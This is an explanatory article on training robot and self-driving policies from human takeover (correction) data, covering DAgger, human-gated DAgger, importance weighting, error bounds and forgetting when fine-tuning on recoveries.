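# Training on correction data gathered only near the edge of failure

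## What is correction data, and why does it come from so few situations?

Correction data is the record of what an overseer does after taking control from an AI system that looked about to fail. The overseer is usually a person, sometimes a program, and the system is most often a robot or a self-driving car. Developers retrain the system on these records so that it can recover from the same trouble on its own next time. Since the overseer steps in only when something is going wrong, nearly all the corrections start close to failure. They contain little about the situations the system is usually in.

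A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car. For forty minutes the car keeps its lane, stops at lights and lets a bus pull out, and the driver does nothing. Then the car drifts towards the kerb on a curved ramp. The driver takes the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane and lets go after five seconds. If the developers keep only the driver's actions as training examples, the whole drive produces five seconds of data, which show a car at an awkward angle near a kerb and the steering that brought it back. The data include no example of a person driving down a straight road, and they don't show whether the driver approved of the earlier forty minutes or merely tolerated them.

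Logs like this exist in large numbers. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) uses takeovers from supervised production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each takeover triggers a 60-second recording, from 30 seconds before the driver stepped in to 30 seconds after, and a drive without a takeover produces no clip. Most of the takeovers involved navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) or obstacles (22.3%). In one illustrated case, the car risked hitting the kerb on a sharply curved ramp. After filtering, 11,162 clips remained, or about 186 hours. Each clip shows more than the safety driver's five seconds, since half of it records what the car did on its own.

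### Copying a driver

The car's policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. A state is the car's situation at one moment, including its position in the lane, its heading and speed, and the positions of the cars around it. An ordinary state is one that the car normally encounters and in which no overseer would step in, such as driving mid-lane on a clear road. A near-failure state is one from which the policy would probably fail soon if no one stepped in, such as when the car is a hand's width from the kerb and still drifting towards it.

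Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to get a policy. People drive, the developers record pairs of state and action, and a supervised learning algorithm adjusts the policy until its outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible. For a continuous action such as steering, a common choice, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out in full, is to minimise the average squared error:

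$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \pi_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $(s_j, a_j)$ are the $M$ recorded pairs. The sum includes only states that the human drivers reached, so the policy's behaviour in any other state is whatever the fit happens to produce.

Good drivers hardly ever come within a hand's width of the kerb. A policy cloned from their driving makes a small steering error and ends up slightly closer to the kerb than any of them did. The training data is thinner there, so its next action is likely to be worse and take it closer still. Covariate shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. Here the policy's own errors cause the shift, and the errors compound.

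More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) used a human player's laps to train a controller to steer a kart in a racing game. Adding laps did not reduce the number of times it fell off the track, because most of the laps were very similar and did not help it learn to recover from its own mistakes. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against one and stayed there, because it had no example of how to get unstuck.

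### DAgger: labels for every state the policy visits

Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A person, whom many papers call the expert, labels the states that the policy itself gets into. The procedure goes as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy runs, and the developers store every state it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
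4. The developers add the newly labelled states to everything collected so far and train a new policy on the total.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2 the expert may share the driving. The general version of the algorithm runs the mixture

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

which means that in round $i$ the system executes the expert's action $\pi^*$ with probability $\beta_i$ and the learned policy's action $\hat\pi_i$ otherwise, with $\beta_i$ shrinking from round to round. This weighted coin settles only who drives. The expert labels every visited state whichever way it falls.

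With one lap per round, the policy never fell off the kart track after 15 rounds. Ross and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of a run instead of its square.

DAgger would require someone to label all forty minutes of the safety driver's trip, including the straight roads, the traffic lights, the bus and the drift towards the kerb. Most of those labels would nearly match what the car did anyway, but they would still constrain the policy in ordinary states. They would also catch small faults, such as braking a little late, that nobody would grab the wheel to correct.

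### Human-gated DAgger: labels only during takeovers

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, replaced the coin with a person. In human-gated DAgger the policy drives until the overseer judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The overseer then takes over, keeps sole control for as long as they like, and hands back when the car is safe again. The rule for who is in control looks much like the earlier mixture:

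$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \bigl(1-g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

The human's policy is $\pi_H$, and $\pi_{N_i}$ is the learned policy (the "novice") in round $i$. The human acts on the full state $x_t$, whereas the novice gets only an observation $o_t$, which may omit parts of the state. The gate $g(x_t)$ is 1 when the human judges that the state is outside the safe set and 0 otherwise. Because of this, either the human or the novice is in control at any moment, and the plus sign never blends their actions.

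The new training data from round $i$ is then

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t)=1\}$$

The condition after the bar skews the data, because a state enters the set only if somebody has already taken over. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) say in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* that this is, strictly speaking, a different method from DAgger, because the expert relabels only the states of predicted failure and then adds the recovery from them.

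| Method | Who is in control while data comes in | States that get an expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The expert | All states the expert reaches |
| DAgger | The policy, or policy and expert by coin toss | All states visited, ordinary ones included |
| Human-gated DAgger | The policy, until the overseer steps in | Only those during a takeover |

The training set still includes ordinary states, because it keeps the first round of demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 labels from these demonstrations and planned five more rounds of 2,000, so by the end about half of the labels came from takeovers. But the ordinary driving in the set is the human's own, recorded before there was a policy to watch. After that, no one labels how the learned policy handles a quiet road. Corrections also become rarer as the policy improves. The last gated round fell short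 of its 2,000 labels because the policy had become good enough to stay out of unsafe regions without help.

The scheme is still in use. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a clothes-folding robot. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. They use the same gate formula and record expert labels only while a person is in control. They treat a falling intervention rate as a practical sign that collecting more data may no longer be necessary.

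### Why practice moved to takeovers

Labelling every state takes a lot of work. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot-arm task controlled at 20 Hz requires 600 labels per run. At that rate, the safety driver's forty minutes would require 48,000. A program that can compute the right action in any state can supply that many labels. The expert in the Super Mario test was such a program, a planner with full access to the game's internals, but for most robot tasks the only expert is a human.

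People are also poor at labelling corrections from a recording. A driver who steers too hard feels it and eases off, but someone labelling a recording gets no such feedback and has to guess how far the wheel should have turned. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured the effect with ten students who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Then, in varying order, each gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the robot's attempts by watching a half-speed video and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, against 40% for those trained on the mix of demonstrations and labels.

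In a follow-up, five of the students steered the arm themselves, then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for moving it in and out. If people cannot reproduce their own steering from a video, their advice on a robot's steering may also be unreliable.

This was a pilot study, and bad labels may not explain the whole gap. Laskey and colleagues also found that the robot's failed attempts had led it into positions that needed complicated escapes, which are harder to learn. The study compared labelling after the fact with complete demonstrations, not with takeovers, so it is stronger evidence against such labelling than for the gate.

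When a coin toss decides whether the expert or the policy has control, the car responds to the driver's hands only some of the time. This feels to the driver like a lag in the steering, and Kelly and colleagues argue that people respond by changing their behaviour, often overcorrecting. When the expert only labels the data afterwards, a half-trained policy has to drive with nobody to stop it from failing, which is tolerable in a racing game but unsafe on a public road.

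Takeovers are also demanding because, as Ablett and colleagues note, somebody has to watch attentively through an indefinite number of runs and react quickly when needed. Some systems therefore automate the decision to take over. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based driving program with access to perfect perception runs alongside the learned policy and intervenes when it detects abnormal actions or a risk of collision. The program doesn't get tired, but like a person it intervenes when something seems to be going wrong, so the data is similarly skewed toward those situations.

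### The original driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested the gate on a two-lane, one-way road, where the learned policy had to weave between stationary cars placed roughly every 30 metres, each in a randomly chosen lane. Cloning, DAgger and human-gated DAgger all started from the same cloned policy and had the same planned budget of extra labels. In simulation, the gated version learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the human's share of control shrank, and the researchers suspected that the perceived lag was degrading the labels.

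They then repeated the comparison on a real car, with simulated obstacles. Cloning produced one collision and six road departures, DAgger one of each, and the gated version none of either. These numbers are tiny, and the published rates imply that cloning and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre. The researchers asked readers to treat the result as a reason for further testing. The gated policy's steering was also 21.1% closer to the human's than DAgger's was, on a standard measure of distance between distributions. But there was an obstacle every 30 metres, so the test included very little of the uneventful driving that a skew towards emergencies might have made worse.

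### The parts of a recorded run

A run with one intervention in it has five parts, and methods differ largely in which of them they keep.

Ordinary driving comes first and usually lasts longest, with the policy in control and the overseer watching. Data recorded while the policy drives is called autonomous data, and human-gated DAgger discards it.

Next, the policy starts to slide towards failure. It is still in control but has made a mistake, perhaps seconds before anyone could notice. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) label this stretch "pre-intervention" to separate it from the rest of the robot's data. Because the robot usually behaves sensibly when left alone, they treat a takeover as evidence that the actions just before it were bad.

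The gate switches at the takeover, and the timing of the takeover depends on the overseer's attention and nerves as well as on the car. Ren and colleagues describe drivers who step in too late and others who step in when the car's plan was reasonable. The first moments after a takeover don't always contain a correction either. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) worked with robot hands that copy an operator's finger positions. If the operator's fingers do not match the robot's at the switch, the first recorded motion may be the operator getting back into alignment, and a policy trained on it would learn that motion as if it were the correction. They show the operator both poses before the switch, and they return the robot to a point within the last five seconds so that the correction starts before the error has grown.

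During the recovery, the overseer steers the system back to a state the policy can handle. This recovery is the core of the correction data. It starts near failure and ends close to ordinary operation, so the end of the record includes some normal driving. The amount depends on the operators' usual practice. In the robot-hand study, operators finish the whole task after taking over, which adds plenty of routine motion, although all of it follows a near-failure.

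Finally, the human hands control back to the policy. In the driving experiment, the human took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Pressing the button recorded the human's judgement that the policy could manage from there, and it ended the labelling just as the driving became ordinary again.

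## What does the skew do to what a policy learns?

Let $d(s)$ be the share of time that runs spend in state $s$, whoever is driving, and let $g(s)$ be the probability that the overseer is in control there. At any single moment the gate is 1 or 0, but over many visits to the same kind of state it averages out to a probability. The correction data then has the density

$$p(s) = \frac{d(s)\,g(s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s d(s)\,g(s)$$

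where $Z$ is the share of all steps that the overseer drives. To get back to the original mix of states, developers can give each sample a weight proportional to $d(s)/p(s)$, and therefore to $1/g(s)$. Statisticians call this importance weighting. If the overseer is in control on one visit in a hundred, each recorded visit stands in for a hundred. If the overseer never takes control in some state, $g(s)$ is zero and the weight does not exist. There is no sample to attach it to either.

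### Ten thousand steps

Suppose the safety driver's car logs 10,000 steps, of which 9,500 are ordinary and 500 are near failure. The driver controls the car in 60% of the near-failure steps. They also control it in 1% of the ordinary ones, mostly because takeovers continue briefly after the danger has passed.

| | Ordinary | Near failure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 9,500 | 500 |
| Probability that the driver is in control, $g$ | 0.01 | 0.6 |
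| Corrections recorded | 95 | 300 |
| Share of all steps | 95% | 5% |
| Share of corrections | 24% | 76% |
| Weight, $1/g$ | 100 | 1.67 |

So 5% of the steps supply 76% of the data. The weights in the last row undo this exactly, since 95 × 100 gives back 9,500 and 300 × 1.67 gives back 500. The price is noise, because a quarter of the samples now carry 95% of the weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size gives

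$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{95\times 100^2 + 300\times 1.67^2} \approx 105$$

An average over the 395 weighted samples is about as reliable as one over 105 samples drawn evenly from the whole drive.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the 95 ordinary samples as a fair draw from ordinary driving. If most of them come from the tail of a recovery, they show a car that has just left a kerb. Cruising down an empty road may have a $g$ of zero, and giving those post-recovery steps a weight of 100 does not make up for that.

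### What the car learns about braking

Now add actions. The driver brakes in 2% of ordinary steps and in 80% of near-failure steps. Suppose the car's sensors do not register how close the kerb is, so that the policy cannot tell the two kinds of state apart. It can learn only one braking rate, and cloning the corrections gives it the average over the 395 samples:

$$\frac{95\times 0.02 + 300\times 0.8}{395} \approx 0.61$$

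Over the whole drive, the driver would have braked in $0.95\times 0.02 + 0.05\times 0.8$ of the steps, or about 6%. The policy brakes in 61% of them, about ten times as often as it should. In the 9,500 ordinary steps, it brakes about 5,800 times, while the driver would have braked 190 times. A policy that always picks its most likely action does even worse, braking at every step because braking has a 61% probability everywhere.

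A policy that brakes 6% of the time everywhere is hardly safe, though, because it brakes in only 30 of the 500 near-failure steps, where the driver would have braked in 400. If a missed brake near a kerb does far more harm than a needless one on a clear road, a developer might prefer the skewed policy. But the 61% came from when the driver tended to take over, and nobody chose it by comparing those harms.

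If the car also has a sensor that measures the distance to the kerb, the policy can learn a separate rate for each kind of state, 2% from the 95 ordinary samples and 80% from the 300 others. Having more samples of one kind does not bias the rate learned for the other, so the skew does no harm when there is plenty of data for both.

The skew can still do some harm when there are only 95 ordinary samples. The standard error on the 2% braking rate is about 1.4 percentage points, and there is a 15% chance that the samples include no braking, in which case the policy learns never to brake on an ordinary road. DAgger would label all 9,500 ordinary steps, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.14 points. These figures assume independent samples, but consecutive frames of a drive are nearly identical, so the real uncertainty is larger.

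The damage therefore depends on how many states the corrections miss, how little data they provide in the states they reach, and whether the policy can distinguish safe moments from dangerous ones. Where none of these is a serious problem, skewed data can be the better choice. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which automates the switch between policy and operator, compared targeted interventions with additional full demonstrations on seven robot tasks. After two rounds, the interventions produced better policies overall, and the automatic version needed about 74% less additional recorded control time than the full demonstrations. Much of the time in a full demonstration goes to states the policy already handles. However, the comparison measured task success, so it would not detect a robot that still finishes the task but has become clumsier in the easy parts.

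### What the overseer sees and the policy does not

Reweighting can bring the braking rate of the car without the kerb sensor from 61% back to 6%, but only with the right weights. Computing them requires $g$ as a function of the full state, including anything the driver noticed that isn't in the log. If the developers have only the car's own observations, every step looks alike, and the driver was in control in 3.95% of them. Every sample then gets the same weight, and the braking rate stays at 61%.

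In the driving experiment by Kelly and colleagues, the policy received only the car's position, heading and speed and its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles. A driver who sees a child between parked cars takes over and brakes, but in the log this looks like a person braking on an empty street. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem, called confounding, from missing data. Methods for covariate shift assume that the mix of observations changes but the right action for a given observation does not, and a hidden variable breaks that assumption. In the paper's one-step route-choice example, the data covers everything and errors cannot compound, and the covariate-shift methods provably change nothing.

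The gate can also depend on the past. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened, although many simulated overseers step in when that action is bad. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases better, and people tended to take over after it had stalled or reversed. Two visits to the same state can therefore have different chances of a takeover, and a $g$ estimated from the state alone averages over them. The people's corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations, so even the 80% in the example may not be what a good driver would do.

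This skew closely resembles what statisticians call the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it using bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have chosen them using information missing from the records, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. A model that predicts well for them may predict badly for the defendants the judge kept in jail, and nobody can check those predictions because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

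The judge's decision to release corresponds to $g$, but the missing data are different. The court lacks an outcome for each jailed defendant, while the developers lack the driver's action for each step the car drove alone. The selection also tends to be reversed, because judges who do their job release the safer defendants and leave the risky cases unlabelled, whereas overseers label the risky states and not the safe ones.

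De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for selection bias often fail here even when the data include all the relevant information. If every judge detains a certain type of defendant, there are no released defendants of that type to reweight. They propose that when experts reliably make the same decision about some kind of case, that decision can fill in for the missing label. The same approach would treat forty minutes without an intervention from the safety driver as a judgement on the car's driving.

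### Weights in large neural networks

The arithmetic so far assumes that a sample with a weight of 100 affects the policy a hundred times as much as a sample with a weight of 1. In a large neural network, this may be true only early in training.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, compared with a factor of 60 in the braking example. Early in training, the weights shifted the network's decisions as intended. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images it classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Seventeen differently weighted versions agreed on 82% of the test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The two figures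 are not quite comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine starting points, which removes some noise. Still, changing the weights seems to have affected the network's decisions no more than changing the random starting point did.

The reason has to do with how a classifier keeps training after it gets every example right. Let $m$ be an example's margin, which measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. For a loss that shrinks exponentially with the margin, a weight $w$ has the following effect:

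$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

Giving an example a weight of 60 has the same effect as moving it about 4.1 units closer to the boundary. Training can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins without limit, and a fixed shift of 4.1 hardly matters once the margins are large. Byrd and Lipton started from earlier proofs of this kind for linear networks. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed a theory for deep networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a student-style replication on toy data and small images, also found that the effect of the weights faded.

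All this applies to a network that can fit every training example. The car without a kerb sensor cannot fit them all, because the same observation comes with braking in some samples and without it in others, so correct weights would keep their effect however long training lasts. But two camera frames are almost never identical, so a large network can memorise each frame's label even if the frame lacks the feature that explains it. Byrd and Lipton ran a similar test by flipping 5% of their labels at random. The network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights again made little difference.

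In practice, developers often stop training well before the effect of the weights has gone. BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases, is usually fine-tuned for three or four passes, but with extreme weights its decisions took more than 100 passes to settle. A policy trained briefly on corrections may therefore still respond to the weights, by an amount that depends on when training stopped.

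In Byrd and Lipton's tests, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, also restored part of the effect, while dropout, another common regulariser, did not. This is awkward because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting that developers choose for other reasons. Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) that a broad class of reweighting methods, including those that adjust the weights during training, ends up close to ordinary unweighted training when the network is large enough. A little regularisation does not change this result if the network still fits its training data well.

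A different loss function may help more. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, used losses that shrink like a power of the margin, $m^{-\alpha}$. With these losses, a weight multiplies the margin by a constant factor instead of shifting it by a constant amount, so its effect does not fade as the margins grow.

Most of this evidence is about classification, whereas steering is a continuous action. The same problem applies to steering because a policy that reproduces every recorded steering angle exactly has zero squared error whatever the weights are, so the weights don't favour one such policy over another. In one regression test, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reweighted a model's pretraining tasks and found a small improvement under large shifts. It found almost no improvement with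 another family of task distributions.

Throwing samples away did change the networks' decisions in Byrd and Lipton's tests. For the safety driver's data, though, restoring the 95-to-5 mix this way would mean keeping all 95 ordinary samples and only five of the 300 near-failure ones. The developers would lose nearly all the recoveries they had put a driver in the car to collect. Mandlekar and colleagues draw equal shares of each batch from corrections and autonomous data. This is less drastic, but the data it adds in ordinary states comes from the policy's own actions.

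### How errors add up over a run

The braking example treats each step separately. On a road, errors compound, so how much harm a mistake does depends on how much of the run is left.

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, also called the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ drives. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that

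$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound has two factors of $T$ because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake and, once off the expert's path, can be wrong at every remaining step. The bound is tight, so on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon.

For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, roughly in proportion to $uT$, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

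$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy in hindsight over the states visited in all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ when the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

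With $T = 1{,}000$, an error rate of 0.0001 and $u = 5$, the cloning bound is 100 units of extra cost, and the DAgger bound is 0.5 units plus the constant. Doubling the length of the run raises the cloning bound to 400 units and the DAgger bound to 1 unit plus the constant.

The two error rates refer to different states. Cloning measures its error where the expert goes, and DAgger measures its error where the policy goes. DAgger can do this because every visited state has a label, and this is the step that fails when only gated states have one. Developers then know the error over the correction data, with density $p$, but the proof needs the error over all visited states, with density $d$. If $\ell(s)$ is the policy's error in state $s$ and $g_{\min}$ is the smallest value of the gate, the two are related by

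$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[\ell(s)] = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\ell(s)}{g(s)}\right] \le \frac{Z}{g_{\min}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}[\ell(s)]$$

In the example, $Z$ is 0.0395 and $g_{\min}$ is 0.01, so a 1% error on the corrections could mean an error of up to 3.95% over the drive. The ratio $Z/g_{\min}$ is a simple case of a coverage coefficient, a term from offline reinforcement learning. If the driver takes over in only one in 10,000 visits to some ordinary state, the ratio is nearly 400, and if the driver never takes over there, the ratio gives no bound on the error.

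Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) constructed a small case where this goes wrong in *Expert Intervention Learning*. A policy starts at a fork. Turning right is safe, but turning left leads to a bad state, where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. The expert is never in control at the fork itself, so the correction data has no label there. A policy that turns right has zero error on the corrections, but so does one that always turns left and then copies the recovery perfectly. Training on the corrections therefore gives no reason to prefer either policy, although the left-turning one needs rescuing on every run.

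The case leaves out the initial demonstrations that Kelly and colleagues keep in their training set, which would show the expert turning right. It is a fair objection to learning from gated labels alone, but a weaker one to the method as they used it. Demonstrations help at a fork that the expert also passes, but much less in states that only the learned policy reaches and that no overseer finds alarming.

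Spencer and colleagues restore the missing step by assuming that the expert leaves the policy alone as long as its actions are good enough and takes over as soon as they are not. An action that draws no intervention then counts as acceptable, so every step that the policy drives has some kind of label, including the 9,405 ordinary steps without a correction in the example. The error in the proof once again covers all the states that the policy visits. The guarantee is weaker than DAgger's, since it covers staying within the acceptable region and copying the expert during takeovers, but not driving like the expert the rest of the time.

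*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes stretches without intervention in the same way, but notes that such methods work well only if the expert intervenes consistently. If people wait for progress to stall before taking over, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, some of the actions they let pass were already bad.

### Why the skew moves

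Developers cannot measure $g$ once and reuse it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) models the gate as a probability $\phi(s,a)$ of intervention for each pair of state and action. The chance of a takeover in a state then depends on what the current policy tends to do there:

$$g_i(s) = \sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$$

Retraining changes $\pi_i$, so it changes the gate even if the overseer's standards stay fixed. It also changes $d$, because a different policy visits different states.

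Suppose that retraining cuts the near-failure steps from 500 to 100 in the next 10,000, and that the driver, who now trusts the car more, is in control in only 0.1% of ordinary steps. The round yields about 10 ordinary corrections and 60 near-failure ones. Near-failure steps are now 1% of all steps but supply 86% of the data, and the effective sample size after reweighting drops from 105 to 10. If greater trust had not changed the driver's habits, the round would have produced 99 ordinary corrections, and the near-failure share would have fallen to 38%.

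The 60 near-failure corrections also come from different situations. The car has learned to handle the curved ramp, so takeovers now happen where the earlier corrections did not help, perhaps when a lorry sheds its load or roadworkers have painted over the lane markings. Takeovers become rarer and more unusual as the policy improves. But if the dataset keeps every round, 85% of its 465 corrections still come from the first, and many of those show how to get out of situations that the new policy no longer gets into.

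Mandlekar and colleagues argue that if the autonomous data is discarded, the old policy's samples no longer constrain the next policy, which may behave quite differently and make new mistakes. Some of those mistakes may occur on roads where the old policy drove well and the driver had no reason to intervene.

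## Does training on corrections make a policy worse in ordinary situations?

It can, and the damage can be severe when corrections are the only training data. In the clearest experiment so far, a robot model lost half its overall success rate within 1,000 training steps and nearly all of it by step 5,000. Mixing earlier data back in prevented the loss. Putting the corrections in a separate module also seems to help, although the evidence for this is harder to interpret.

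Training a policy only on corrections can make it worse in ordinary situations, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes parameters that the old skills also depend on, and the training loss does not measure the damage because it no longer includes the old situations.

### Ten tasks for one robot model

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) started with π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model that breaks movements into tokens and predicts them one after another. They trained it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and tested it on ten of these tasks with 50 runs each. It succeeded in 59.8% of all runs, but in only 32.0% of runs on the five tasks where it failed most often. They then collected new data for only those five tasks.

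A detector called INSIGHT, rather than a human overseer, triggered the interventions. At each step, it uses the model's token probabilities to predict whether the robot needs help. In the main version of the experiment, Karli and Fitzgerald reset the simulator to the first state in each run where INSIGHT predicted a need for help, then recorded an expert demonstrating the rest of the task. They then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on different mixtures of old and new data.

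| Fine-tuning data and method | All ten tasks | Five targeted tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Recoveries only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recoveries only, very low learning rate | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Recoveries only, very low learning rate and weight penalty | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| Recoveries and old data for the targeted tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
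| Recoveries and old data for all ten tasks | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| Recoveries and all old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| New complete demonstrations and all old data | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |

The last row is a control. The same number of new demonstrations, recorded from the start of each task, barely helped, so the recoveries were a much better use of the expert's time, but training on them alone caused problems.

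### Corrections alone

A success rate of 0.4% is one run in 250. The starting model had succeeded in 80 of 250 on the same tasks, so training on the recoveries almost eliminated success on the tasks it was meant to improve. This result came from step 1,000, the best of the saved versions. By step 5,000, overall success had fallen to 2.6%.

Karli and Fitzgerald's explanation is that recoveries cover too narrow a range of situations to preserve what the model already did well. That fits the five other tasks, but it is less obvious why the targeted tasks should suffer most. One possible reason, which is an interpretation and not a measured result, is that the recordings contain no beginnings. A test run starts with the objects untouched. For the targeted tasks, the new data pairs the instruction only with movements from the middle and end of the task, so the model may start making those movements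 straight away. To succeed, it has to reach the middle and then finish:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach the middle})\times P(\text{finish}\mid\text{reach the middle})$$

If the first probability drops to 1%, even perfect recoveries leave success at 1%.

The order of the collapse fits this account. In a second set of runs, with a differently trained version of the detector, success on the targeted tasks had already fallen to 4.0% after 500 steps, while success on the other five tasks was still 74.0%. The new data never pairs the other tasks' instructions with mid-task movements. But the policy was already weak on the targeted tasks, and weak skills might degrade first whatever the cause. The account fits less well with a later result from the same training run. By step 4,500, the best of all ten tasks was a targeted one, with 12 successes in 50. Perhaps the detector had triggered requests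 for help early in that task, so the recordings included most of its beginning.

Starting the damaged model from the states where the recordings began would test whether the missing beginnings are the main problem. If it failed to finish the task from there too, fine-tuning must have done broader damage.

An experiment on a real robot suggests broader damage. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to stand books up on a shelf and another to fit a belt around two pulleys, using 150 demonstrations for each. The book policy succeeded in 40% of trials and the belt policy in 20%. They then collected 50 correction episodes in each of three ways. In the first, a person took over the robot completely. In the second, a person nudged the arm by a handle while the policy kept running. In the third, people watched the policy fail and then recorded complete new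 demonstrations from similar starting positions.

Fine-tuning on the new data alone lowered success by 30 percentage points on the books and 15 on the belt, averaged over the three kinds of data. The complete demonstrations included beginnings, yet fine-tuning on them alone cut success on the books from 40% to 5%. Fine-tuning on takeovers alone cut it to 20%. Each score comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 5% and 20% means little, but a fall from eight successes to one is hard to attribute to chance. A small, narrow dataset can therefore cause a collapse by itself, even when it includes beginnings.

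In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald always mixed the complete demonstrations with old data. They did not train a version on complete demonstrations alone, so it is impossible to tell how much of the collapse came from selecting states near failure and how much would have come from fine-tuning on any small set of new recordings for five tasks.

### A case where failures alone did no harm

Training only on failures does not always cause forgetting. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers started with a small language model already trained on SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. They had a larger model write new sentence pairs, and kept only those that the small model got wrong and for which three other models all gave the intended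 label. They retrained the small model on different mixtures of these failures and the original examples.

| Training mixture | Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.48% |
| Failures only | 90.54% |
| One failure per original example | 90.78% |
| Two failures per original example | 92.33% |
| Four failures per original example | 92.60% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test rose by two points even without any original examples in the training data. It also rose on two other test sets, one of them deliberately difficult. Adding a small share of original examples helped further, but training on equal parts original examples and corrections was barely better than using no original examples.

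The task differs from robot control in two ways that probably matter. First, each sentence pair is a complete example with its own answer. The data therefore can't leave out the beginning of a task, and one mistake does not lead the model into a worse situation. Second, the generated pairs reuse sentences from the original dataset, which keeps them close to ordinary examples.

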